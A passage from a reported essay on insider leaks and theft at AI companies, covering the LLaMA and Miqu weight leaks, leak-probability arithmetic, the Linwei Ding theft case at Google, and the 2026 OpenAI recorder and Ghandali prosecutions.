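Mensch did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak. If the company gave each customer's copy a different watermark, it could have identified the customer from the mark, but not the particular employee. Mensch named neither the customer nor the employee, and no lawsuit or criminal charge is known to have followed. The leak may have helped Mistral's reputation. The Decoder reported that in early tests by users, the old model mostly matched or beat the strongest model Mistral had released openly, and that on one benchmark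 only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

Mistral shared its model with far fewer recipients than Meta did, and could presumably have learned a good deal about each customer first. But a developer that approves an organisation lets that organisation decide which of its staff get access. The employee who leaked Miqu may never have personally promised Mistral anything. Mistral was relying on the customer to vet its own staff and make them keep an agreement that the customer had signed.

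### The arithmetic of many recipients

Both leaks needed only one person. Suppose that each of N people leaks a model with probability p, and that nobody's choice affects anyone else's. Each person keeps the promise with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table gives this chance for two invented values of p.

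| People with access | Each leaks with probability 1 in 10,000 | Each leaks with probability 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 4,000 | 33% | 98% |

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, a leak becomes more likely than not once about 700 people have access. A developer with 4,000 recipients could hold the chance of a leak to 10% only if no more than about 1 in 38,000 such people would ever break the promise. A background check probably couldn't establish that level of reliability, especially if it started from an email address.

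One of the 4,000 LLaMA recipients leaked the models, but 1 in 4,000 is not a reliable estimate of p, because after the first leak nobody had any reason to leak the same models again. It is also unclear how many of the 4,000 already had access on 3 March.

A developer that counts the companies with access to a model, instead of the people, would badly underestimate the risk of a leak. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but the security executive David Lindner said in Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. "It was bound to happen," he added. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is 4% with 40 recipients and 98% with 4,000.

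The assumption that recipients decide independently is doubtful, because people given the same model face the same temptation. Meta told Vice that it had shared earlier language models in a similar way, and Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model from a major technology firm to leak. LLaMA was unusually attractive because, by Meta's account, its 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests, and it could run on a single chip that cost a few dollars an hour to rent. Many recipients who would not have considered leaking a less attractive model may have considered leaking this one.

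When recipients are tempted by the same models, leaks cluster, with several would-be leakers for some models and none for others. For the same average p, the chance of at least one leak is then lower than the formula implies. For example, suppose that half of all models have no would-be leakers, and that each recipient of the other half leaks with probability 1 in 500. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that a model with 1,000 recipients leaks falls from 63% to 43%. A developer whose model is one that people want, however, faces an 86% chance.

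Other factors have the opposite effect. A developer that approves more people usually knows less about each of them, so p tends to rise with N. A recipient who remembers that nobody publicly punished the LLaMA leaker may also worry less about sharing the next model.

### What the gates did

Gated access is a form of trust because the developer gives up some control in return for a promise. Meta relied almost entirely on that promise, since its vetting was light and it could not see or limit what recipients did with the weights after downloading them. A personal download link or a watermark may help identify a leaker afterwards, but it deters only people who know about it and expect the developer to act.

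Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". He said the model was still fairly closed to the general public, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Meta's access restrictions mostly held back people who were willing to respect them. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, worried that the leak would hurt those people. She told The Verge that companies would be more reluctant to share their work if people ignored the terms on which they shared it.

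Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on Meta's own servers. Under that arrangement, a user can still share a password or misuse the model, but the developer can close the account, and the weights stay on its servers. Researchers cannot study the model's internals or retrain it as freely, though, and Meta had released LLaMA partly for that kind of work. The two leaks are therefore strong evidence against relying on promises to protect downloadable weights, but weaker evidence against gated access like Anthropic's for Mythos, where approved users never hold the weights.

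Meta soon stopped trying to restrict its models to selected researchers. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta (2023) released the weights of Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use. It argued that openness was safer because thousands of developers and researchers could find and fix problems. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, according to its *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covers a model released in 2025, still let people pass on copies with an attribution notice.

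Meta may have been moving towards giving its models away before the leak, rather than being forced into it. The New York Times reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long argued for open source, and that before LLaMA came out, Zuckerberg had told him he was right. If Meta was already moving in that direction, it had little reason to pursue the person who had given a model away early. The lack of any known punishment may reflect Meta's business plans more than the difficulty of catching leakers.

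### The harms people feared

When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that nobody fully understood what these models could do, so each model in wide circulation was another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability.

Three months later, Hawley and Blumenthal could point to only mild uses of LLaMA. Some people had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Researchers at Stanford University had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it and then withdrawn their public demonstration. The NZ Herald reported that one of the researchers got the system to produce racist text and advice on disposing of a dead body. The answers were worrying, but they came from a test with no known victim, at a university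 laboratory, the kind of recipient Meta had wanted to reach.

Other researchers doubted that the leak mattered much. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that there were no documented cases of the predicted wave of malicious use of language models, but The Verge quoted them within days of the leak, too early to judge its effects. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat in June that releasing LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk. He said that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was developing an open alternative to LLaMA, thought that spammers had much cheaper ways of writing spam.

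No major fraud or hacking campaign appears to have been traced to the leaked weights. This is only modest reassurance, because criminals have no reason to disclose which model they used, and after July 2023 they could download Llama 2 instead. The leaked models were also weak by present standards. The apparent lack of serious harm from a rival to GPT-3 is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody leaked a model that could find and exploit flaws in important software.

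### Why employees may behave differently

An approved recipient has much weaker ties to the developer than an employee does. The LLaMA applicants did not depend on Meta for a salary, and most probably never met anyone who worked there. Losing a research licence is a small penalty compared with losing a career, especially once anyone can download the model for free. Even if someone could measure how often approved recipients break their promises, it would be a mistake to apply that rate to a laboratory's own engineers.

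The leakers may also have felt they were doing little wrong. Meta had talked about "democratizing access", and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly". An engineer with access to an unreleased model is less likely to think the company wouldn't mind a leak.

The arithmetic does apply to employees, since a large developer may let thousands of them use a new model. Nobody is known to have paid either leaker, and Mensch attributed the Mistral leak to enthusiasm. Pay and shares help employees resist a bribe, but they may do less to restrain an employee who thinks a model should be public and expects to stay anonymous.

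## Whether theft is noticed: how a Google engineer took files unnoticed

Google had much closer ties to Linwei Ding than Meta had to its LLaMA applicants. It paid and trained him, logged his activity on its network and controlled which documents he could open. He still copied its files for almost a year, and Google did not find out until nearly eight months after that.

Ding's copying of the files is among the best-established facts in any of these cases. In June 2026 Judge Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts or order a new trial on them. He cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). The judge later acquitted Ding of espionage, and Ding is appealing the theft convictions.

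### What Google had in place

Ding signed an employment agreement in February 2019 and started work as a software engineer on 13 May, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He promised to use Google's confidential information only for Google's benefit and to keep no copies when he left. He also agreed not to take outside work that related directly to Google's business.

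There was little for hiring checks to find in Ding's background. He had a master's degree from the University of Southern California and had worked for two American chip-design firms. The Wire China, a news site that covers Chinese business, dated his first exchanges with a recruiter in China to August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google.

On paper, Google had strong access controls and monitoring. The US Department of Justice stated that only employees whose jobs related to the documents Ding later took could open them. Software monitored certain data transfers out of the company's network, and Google logged uploads to storage services such as Google Drive. Automated tools and analysts searched records of badge scans and logins for signs of malicious activity. If someone used an employee's badge in one place and that employee's account in another, the security team should have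 received an "Impossible Location Signal". Google also automatically restricted network access for staff travelling to China.

Prosecutors had a reason to make these measures sound impressive, because their trade-secret charges depended on them. When the charges became public in March 2024, Google spokesman Jose Castaneda also said the company had "strict safeguards" against theft, according to the online encyclopaedia article *United States v. Linwei Ding*.

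### How the files left

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so he could open many of the relevant documents without breaking any rules. He habitually took notes, and he collected text and screenshots from Google's internal site in the Notes application on his company laptop. On 21 May 2022 he turned 129 of these notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The Wire China reported that by July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 that prosecutors considered trade secrets.

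Google's monitoring failed here, particularly the software that watched for transfers. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a Google security manager told the jury Ding had got past the company's systems by cutting and pasting. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, testified that the software relied on contextual information, such as who had written a document and which internal folder it came from. Pasting the contents into a note removed that information. The software might have caught someone moving an original document to a personal account, but it was much less likely to flag what looked like an employee's own notes.

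The volume of data made Ding harder to spot. Google's security staff testified that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. At that rate, it would have recorded about two billion events between Ding's first upload and 2 May 2023, when this run of uploads ended. The government put his total at 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. If each document counted as one event, Ding accounted for about one event in 1.7 million. A detector that flagged one innocent event in 10,000 would have produced 600 false alarms a day.

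These figures explain why nobody could inspect every upload, but they are a weaker excuse for missing Ding's. An analyst looking for unusual bursts of activity might have noticed 129 files going to a personal account in one day, even without knowing what the files contained. That depends on how many other employees uploaded files in similar bursts for harmless reasons, which is not publicly known. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats had been "horrific".

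It is harder to say whether the limits on access failed, because Ding may have needed the files he took for his job. The US Department of Justice said he wrote software that helped GPUs, AI chips that Google buys from another company, run efficiently. Three of the seven categories of stolen secrets concerned TPUs, the chips that Google designs itself, which seem to fall outside that job. But The Wire China reported that he worked on both kinds of chip, and prosecutors accepted that his duties entitled him to see material on the data centres' hardware. If he needed everything he took, access limits could not have prevented the theft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), Google called him a junior employee, yet he had access to valuable designs.

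### Two companies in China

Ding was looking for another job while he was copying files. The recruiter had introduced him to six Chinese companies by early 2022, with little success. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June, Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He accepted the offer and never told Google about it.

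Messages shown at the trial suggest Ding knew he was handling confidential material. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him to tell colleagues about Google's internal document library and whether any confidentiality requirements applied to it. Ding replied that the requirements covered the documents, but not what a person knew after leaving the job. By then he had uploaded hundreds of the documents.

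Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. At a meeting on 17 April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive told potential investors that Ding was its chief technology officer. The period of theft that prosecutors charged ends that day, but Ding uploaded other confidential files until 2 May. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail.

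Ding left Rongshu in late April and began setting up his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for linking thousands of AI chips. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. In August he uploaded a product video from his work computer and opened it to anyone with the link. Prosecutors said the video explained Google's technology. *Google Worker In IP Theft Trial Impersonated Exec, Jury Hears* (Eslinger, 2026) reports an FBI agent's testimony that Ding also named a Google vice-president as a reference and used a fake email account to impersonate him. The day before MiraclePlus was due to call the supposed vice-president, Ding downloaded voice-changing software to his work laptop.

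Google forbade this kind of outside work but seems to have relied on Ding to declare it. The safeguards that prosecutors listed included no check for undisclosed jobs. Continued vetting after he was hired might have turned up Rongshu, which was presenting him to investors, or Zhisuan, which he incorporated in October 2023, after he had already taken the trade secrets.

### The warning in December

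Google nearly discovered the thefts that December. On the 2nd, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed within six days. Some of the files contained information about its employees, and the security team worried that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. It is unclear why Google's monitoring detected this upload after missing so many others.

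Google's restrictions on network use from China had not prevented the upload. Its security staff may not have realised that Ding was in China, because he had given his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time. She scanned it at his office building on 4, 6 and 8 December. She testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money for a start-up. She also said that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office in 2023.

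Google could have known from the laptop's network address that Ding was in China, while his badge was being used in California. The Impossible Location Signal was meant to catch this mismatch, but Google failed to flag it, according to The Wire China. If many employees were lending out their badges, most such alerts would have come from people avoiding the office, and the security team may have had reason to discount them.

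On 8 December Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called Ding by video at 9 a.m. in California, 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. According to the badge records, Ding was at the office that day. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google. He denied having another job or looking for one, although he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing two weeks earlier.

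Fuller had Ding sign a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. Fuller then closed the case, though Ding's first personal account still held about 14,000 pages of that information.

Monitoring had partly worked, since it flagged one upload among millions and a person followed it up. But Google's logs also recorded the earlier uploads, which investigators found three weeks later by searching Ding's network history. The same search on 8 December would probably have found them too. Fuller instead took Ding's word, so Google responded to a suspected broken promise by asking him for another promise. That may be a sensible way to treat an employee who has copied some files while thinking about a new job, especially if there are many such employees, but it does not protect against someone who is prepared to lie.

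Ding soon broke the new promise. He downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, so he had already signed the statement. Google's network monitoring was unlikely to catch the download, because the files went from a personal account to a personal computer. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria doubted that the download was a theft, since Ding had already stolen the same files by uploading them, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. If the download doesn't count, the last theft happened almost eight months before Fuller made his call.

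On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned by email on 26 December.

### How Google found out

Ding had presented Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. On one slide, he claimed that "we" had developed Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade" it. MiraclePlus published an account of the event the next day, with a biography that mentioned his work at Google.

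Google learned of the presentation more than a month later, from someone outside the company whose identity is not public. The Wire China reported that the tip arrived late on 28 December, while prosecutors dated Google's discovery to about the 29th. Earlier on the 28th, two days after resigning, Ding had tried to open a series of internal documents. Access limits blocked him from some of them, but his attempts did not prompt the security team to investigate.

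Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip. The next morning he entered the campus at 7:30 with a guest badge and repeatedly tried and failed to log in. But his laptop still worked, and at about 8:00 he deleted thousands of the PDFs from it. Google locked the laptop remotely half an hour later. The deletions did little to help him, because the logs recorded them and he had left copies in his personal account, which the FBI searched on 13 January.

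Investigators who searched Ding's network history found uploads going back to 21 May 2022, so the theft had gone undetected for about 19 months. The fourth premise of the trusted-insider argument, that a company notices a breach quickly, was badly wrong in this case.

Google's discovery of the theft also depended on Ding's own publicity. A thief who kept quiet about Google's technology would not have prompted the same tip. Google might still have caught him by reviewing his activity before his last day, 5 January, but Fuller had already closed the only known inquiry, and Ding's flight was nine days after the discovery.

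Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024, and the company referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and interviewed him. A judge later barred prosecutors from using his answers because the agents had not properly informed him of his rights, but allowed the evidence from his devices, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*. A grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March, and he was arrested the next day.

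### What he took and what he did not

The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors charged Ding with four thefts and counted more than 500 confidential files. Eleven months later they counted more than 1,000, and at trial the count was 1,255. They argued that 105 of these documents, totaling more than 2,000 pages, contained trade secrets. Finding the uploads evidently took much less time than working out what was in them.

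The alleged secrets fell into seven categories. Three covered the TPUs, including the internal specifications of the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that distributes work among them. Two covered the equivalent machines and software for GPUs. The other two covered a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines, and its software. None covered model weights, so nobody could have used the files to run a copy of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

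Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone else, or that he had opened the notes after uploading them. "He never used them, he never transferred them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. The video for MiraclePlus is the closest thing to a known disclosure, if prosecutors were right about what it showed. There is also no sign that Ding's company, Zhisuan, built a working copy of Google's system. In late 2023 it had two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

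Experts disagreed about how much the documents would have helped a competitor. A government witness said Google's technology was extremely valuable to competitors and not publicly available (Miller, 2026, *Google data center technology extremely valuable, not public, US jury told*). Prosecutors said the documents would let a rival "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, thought it implausible that anyone could reproduce the system from the documents, but accepted that competitors would value some of the information (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*).

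Both sides could be largely right. A small start-up could not build a supercomputer from 105 documents, but a large company with its own chip designers might have used them to avoid several expensive mistakes. The long delay in detection seems to have done Google little harm, perhaps partly because the thief was unable to make much use of the documents, though Google could not have counted on that.

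### Whether the files were secrets

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied documents. One of them, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that he might have been a bad employee but that this was not a crime. They described the copies as personal notes, and their main legal argument was that the documents were not trade secrets.

Krsulich argued that much of the technology in the files already appeared in Google's patents, which anyone can read, and that Google had marked even a cartoon "Confidential", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She said each piece of information had little value by itself, like a single piece of a complex puzzle.

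The other part concerned Google's safeguards. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Some of the documents carried no confidentiality notice, and Fondo told the jury that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system.

The figure of 160,000 is hard to reconcile with prosecutors' statement in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them. The defence applied the figure to "many" of the documents, so Google may have restricted some tightly and others hardly at all. Access limits did little to protect the widely available ones. If each of 160,000 people independently had a one in 100,000 chance of stealing a document, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 80%.

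The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted Ding on every count. To convict, it had to find that at least some of the documents were trade secrets and that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them. It also had to mark which documents qualified. The defence stated in a March 2026 filing that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proved beyond a reasonable doubt, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). That would leave 15 proved secrets, far fewer than the 105 that prosecutors presented. Jurors who were unsure about a document would have left it unmarked, so the other 97 were not necessarily public or worthless.

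The verdict also doesn't establish how good Google's security was. The law requires reasonable measures, which may not be effective ones. Google could meet that standard with its badges, logs, training and signed agreements, even though its investigators looked through the logs only after an outsider's tip.

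## Whether vetting could have caught it: the OpenAI recording device and the engineers accused over Iran

When Google hired Ding in 2019, it had little reason to worry about his record, and his ties to Chinese companies came later. Two prosecutions from 2026 help show whether he was unusual in this. In one, the government accuses an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a meeting room. In the other, it accuses three engineers of taking files from Google and other technology companies and opening some of the material in Iran. Nearly everything known about the alleged conduct comes from prosecutors, and all four defendants are presumed innocent.

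### The recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He had previously worked at Meta, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (Combs, 2026).

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff checking a conference room used by executives found an audio recorder behind the television, powered by one of the television's USB ports. Someone had hidden the recorder in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. The US Department of Justice said OpenAI had determined that the recorder was planted around 28 September.

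OpenAI asked its own AI models to identify the device, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). The evidence connecting the device to Alfozan came from cameras and a bag. Footage from before the discovery showed him near the room on several dates. He was not authorized to enter the room or join its meetings, but being near it is weak evidence by itself, since people walk past meeting rooms all day.

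The complaint's account of 5 October is harder to explain innocently. It alleges that he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. He also left a bag unattended in a different room, and security staff who opened it found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). The FBI arrested him four days later, and OpenAI fired him. By 5 October the company knew about the first recorder and may have been waiting for someone to come back for it, so his entry that day reveals little about how well OpenAI normally guarded the room.

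Prosecutors also say Alfozan prepared before 28 September by using a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. They accuse him of using his wife's account on an AI chatbot to research how to build a recorder that would run continuously, respond to speech, let someone listen live and encrypt what it saved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had evidence that he planned to hide others around the office. If he did build the recorder with a chatbot's help, that is at least as consistent with an engineer working alone as with one backed by an intelligence service.

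Alfozan is charged with a single count of intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 before Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). At a hearing in November, Chhabria said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

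In October investigators were considering a charge of economic espionage, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). They wanted to know whether he had planned to give OpenAI's information to Saudi officials. EconoTimes did not report that he had passed anything on.

The accusations grew in late November. Prosecutors now say that Alfozan uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI had earlier said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. Both statements could be true, because a company has many other kinds of confidential documents.

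In a motion of 25 November, prosecutors said investigators had also found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, some as recent as September 2026, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, and many involved discussions that may contain trade secrets.

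If this is right, OpenAI's quick discovery looks less impressive. A recorder that sat in one room from a Monday to a Wednesday could hardly have captured dozens of meetings, so the recording had probably started earlier. OpenAI would then have found only the last device within two days, and the recording would have gone undetected for longer than that, by an unknown amount.

### The argument over Saudi Arabia

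Prosecutors say that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to return home to work on a planned AI venture. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Focal News reported that he was also in touch with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry.

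None of these messages, as prosecutors have described them, mentions a recorder. In other messages, Alfozan said he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). An engineer with no intention of spying might say the same while considering a job abroad. The remark suggests that the shares were keeping him at OpenAI, but an employee can stay for the shares and still betray the company.

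Alfozan, his wife and their baby son had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. They were due to leave on 12 October, three days after his arrest, and prosecutors said he had been "mere days" from fleeing. His wife and son left without him, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for.

The defence gives a more ordinary account. Alfozan has lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and the University of California, Berkeley, and has been a permanent resident since 2020. He had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. His lawyers say the couple planned to spend about two months of paternity leave with their son, an American citizen by birth, and then return to the Bay Area. They also say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the day prosecutors allege he installed the recorder.

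The timing of the tickets helps him only if the recording began on 28 September. If recordings exist from well before that, he may have bought the tickets after he started recording. The citizenship application is better evidence for the defence. Someone planning to leave for good would have little use for an American passport, although he might have applied before he decided to leave.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who handled bail, first ordered the Saudi engineer held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear for trial, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the engineer's bail. Tse asked, "Even if I set it at $10 million?" and said the offer looked like a blank cheque.

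Five weeks later, on 24 November, Tse changed his mind. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors objected that this assumed, "without support", that their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, and set a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to put up $500,000 and three long-standing friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

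Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke Alfozan's release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him as much reason to leave as before. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, as KQED reported in *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His lawyer says he has kept to every condition of his release. Tse's remark undercuts the popular description of Alfozan as a Saudi spy, but it does not weaken the interception charge, because a bail ruling concerns whether a defendant will turn up for trial.

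### Three engineers and a trip to Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her younger sister Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. All three lived in San Jose and worked for companies that develop mobile processors. The sisters had worked at Google before moving to a business identified in the indictment as Company 3, and Khosravi worked at Company 2. These details come from *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

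The files they allegedly took covered processor security, cryptography and other technologies. Nothing in the announcement concerns AI models or the chips that train them, so the case is poor evidence about which AI secrets are at risk. But it is relevant to how Google, also an AI developer, monitors its staff.

The indictment alleges that Samaneh, while working at Google, sent hundreds of files, including trade secrets, to an outside communications platform where the three defendants had channels bearing their first names. Soroor allegedly sent numerous Google files to the same channels while she worked at the company. Khosravi never worked at Google, according to the indictment's account of their careers, but copies of its trade secrets allegedly ended up on his work device at Company 2 and on Soroor's at Company 3.

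Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and in August 2023 the company cut off her access. She then allegedly signed an affidavit saying she had not shared its confidential information outside the company. Prosecutors say this was false, and that she and her husband soon began looking up how to delete messages and how long phone companies keep them. In December 2023, Google also accepted a signed assurance from Ding. A signed denial may make it easier to sue or prosecute someone later, but it does not recover any files.

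According to the indictment, the couple then switched methods and, over several months, photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential information from Google and Company 2. A transfer monitor cannot record a photograph taken with a separate phone, because no file leaves the company's network. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh allegedly photographed her husband's work screen about 24 times. Those pictures were allegedly opened in Iran on one of her personal devices, and Khosravi also opened other Company 2 secrets there.

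The announcement does not name anyone in Iran who received the material. Prosecutors charged the three with conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction. They did not charge economic espionage, so they do not have to prove that anyone meant to help the Iranian government. The obstruction count carries the longest maximum sentence, 20 years in prison. The defendants' next hearing, on 20 February 2026, was to settle who would represent them.

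The arrests came about two and a half years after Google's discovery. Google cut off Samaneh's access much sooner, which probably stopped her from copying anything new from its systems. But the company could not reach what she already had on her own devices or control what she could see at Company 2.

### What checks could have found

Hiring checks are best at catching lies about the past, such as a false name or an invented degree. None of the charges involves such a lie. The table shows what a check might have found about each of the four, assuming prosecutors are right about the facts.

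| Person | At hiring | Only later | By no ordinary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | Saudi citizenship; perhaps the royal's approaches, if he disclosed them | Interest in a Saudi job; questions about rooms and calendars | His purpose; research under his wife's name |
| Samaneh Ghandali | At Google, nothing known; at Company 3, perhaps Google's suspicions | Transfers to an outside platform | Photographs of her husband's screen |
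| Soroor Ghandali | Perhaps a sister in the same industry | Transfers from Google; its files on her Company 3 device | What she and her relatives meant to do with the files |
| Khosravi | Perhaps a wife at another technology company | Google's files on his Company 2 device | Whether he would let his wife see his screen |

In July 2025 Alfozan would have looked like a strong candidate. He had studied at two leading universities, worked in the Bay Area for about a decade, and become a permanent resident, a status the US government grants only after fingerprint and security checks. Even if a recruiter had learned of his Saudi bank accounts, they would have seemed unremarkable for a Saudi citizen.

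A better check at hiring might have uncovered only the royal's messages, some of which prosecutors date to 2025. OpenAI could have asked every applicant whether a foreign government or someone close to one was trying to recruit them. But a yes would have been hard to act on, because Gulf states openly compete for AI engineers and an applicant who mentions an offer from Riyadh may just be negotiating. OpenAI would also have had almost no way to detect a lie. California law generally forbids employers to demand access to an employee's private messages, except when they are investigating suspected misconduct.

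The same question would have been more useful in the summer of 2026. By then Alfozan had allegedly agreed that Saudi Arabia needed him more and was staying at OpenAI until his shares vested. If he had declared this, the company could have limited his access to its most sensitive work while he decided. People with US security clearances have to report certain foreign contacts for as long as they hold the clearance. An AI company can write a similar rule into its contracts, but it doesn't have the government's power to check the answers.

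His questions about room capacities and calendars may have been the best warning, if OpenAI could read the logs of the tool he used. Each question has an innocent explanation, because people book rooms. Repeated questions about executive rooms, from an engineer who had no meetings there, would have been stranger. To notice them, OpenAI would have had to monitor what employees try to learn about the company, as well as the files they move.

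The chatbot research is harder to judge. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI may have had a record of someone asking how to build the recorder. But the account was in his wife's name, and searching customers' private conversations for signs of disloyal staff would betray the customers, a much larger group than the staff. A single question about speech-triggered recording would also look like a hobby project.

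No vetting could have revealed why Alfozan wanted the recordings, and prosecutors had not given a motive by his first detention hearing. An employee might bug an executive room for a foreign government, or to learn about upcoming layoffs, a share sale or a product that would affect his own prospects. Questions about foreign ties would not identify an employee acting for such personal reasons.

In the Google case, family ties matter more than anything in the defendants' histories. Google could vet the sisters but not Khosravi, who had never applied for a job there. Company 2 could vet Khosravi but had no relationship with his wife, who allegedly photographed its secrets. Vetting individuals doesn't account for people who live together and can see each other's screens. A company could ask staff whether a relative works for a competitor, but in Silicon Valley many would say yes, and nearly all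 of them would be harmless.

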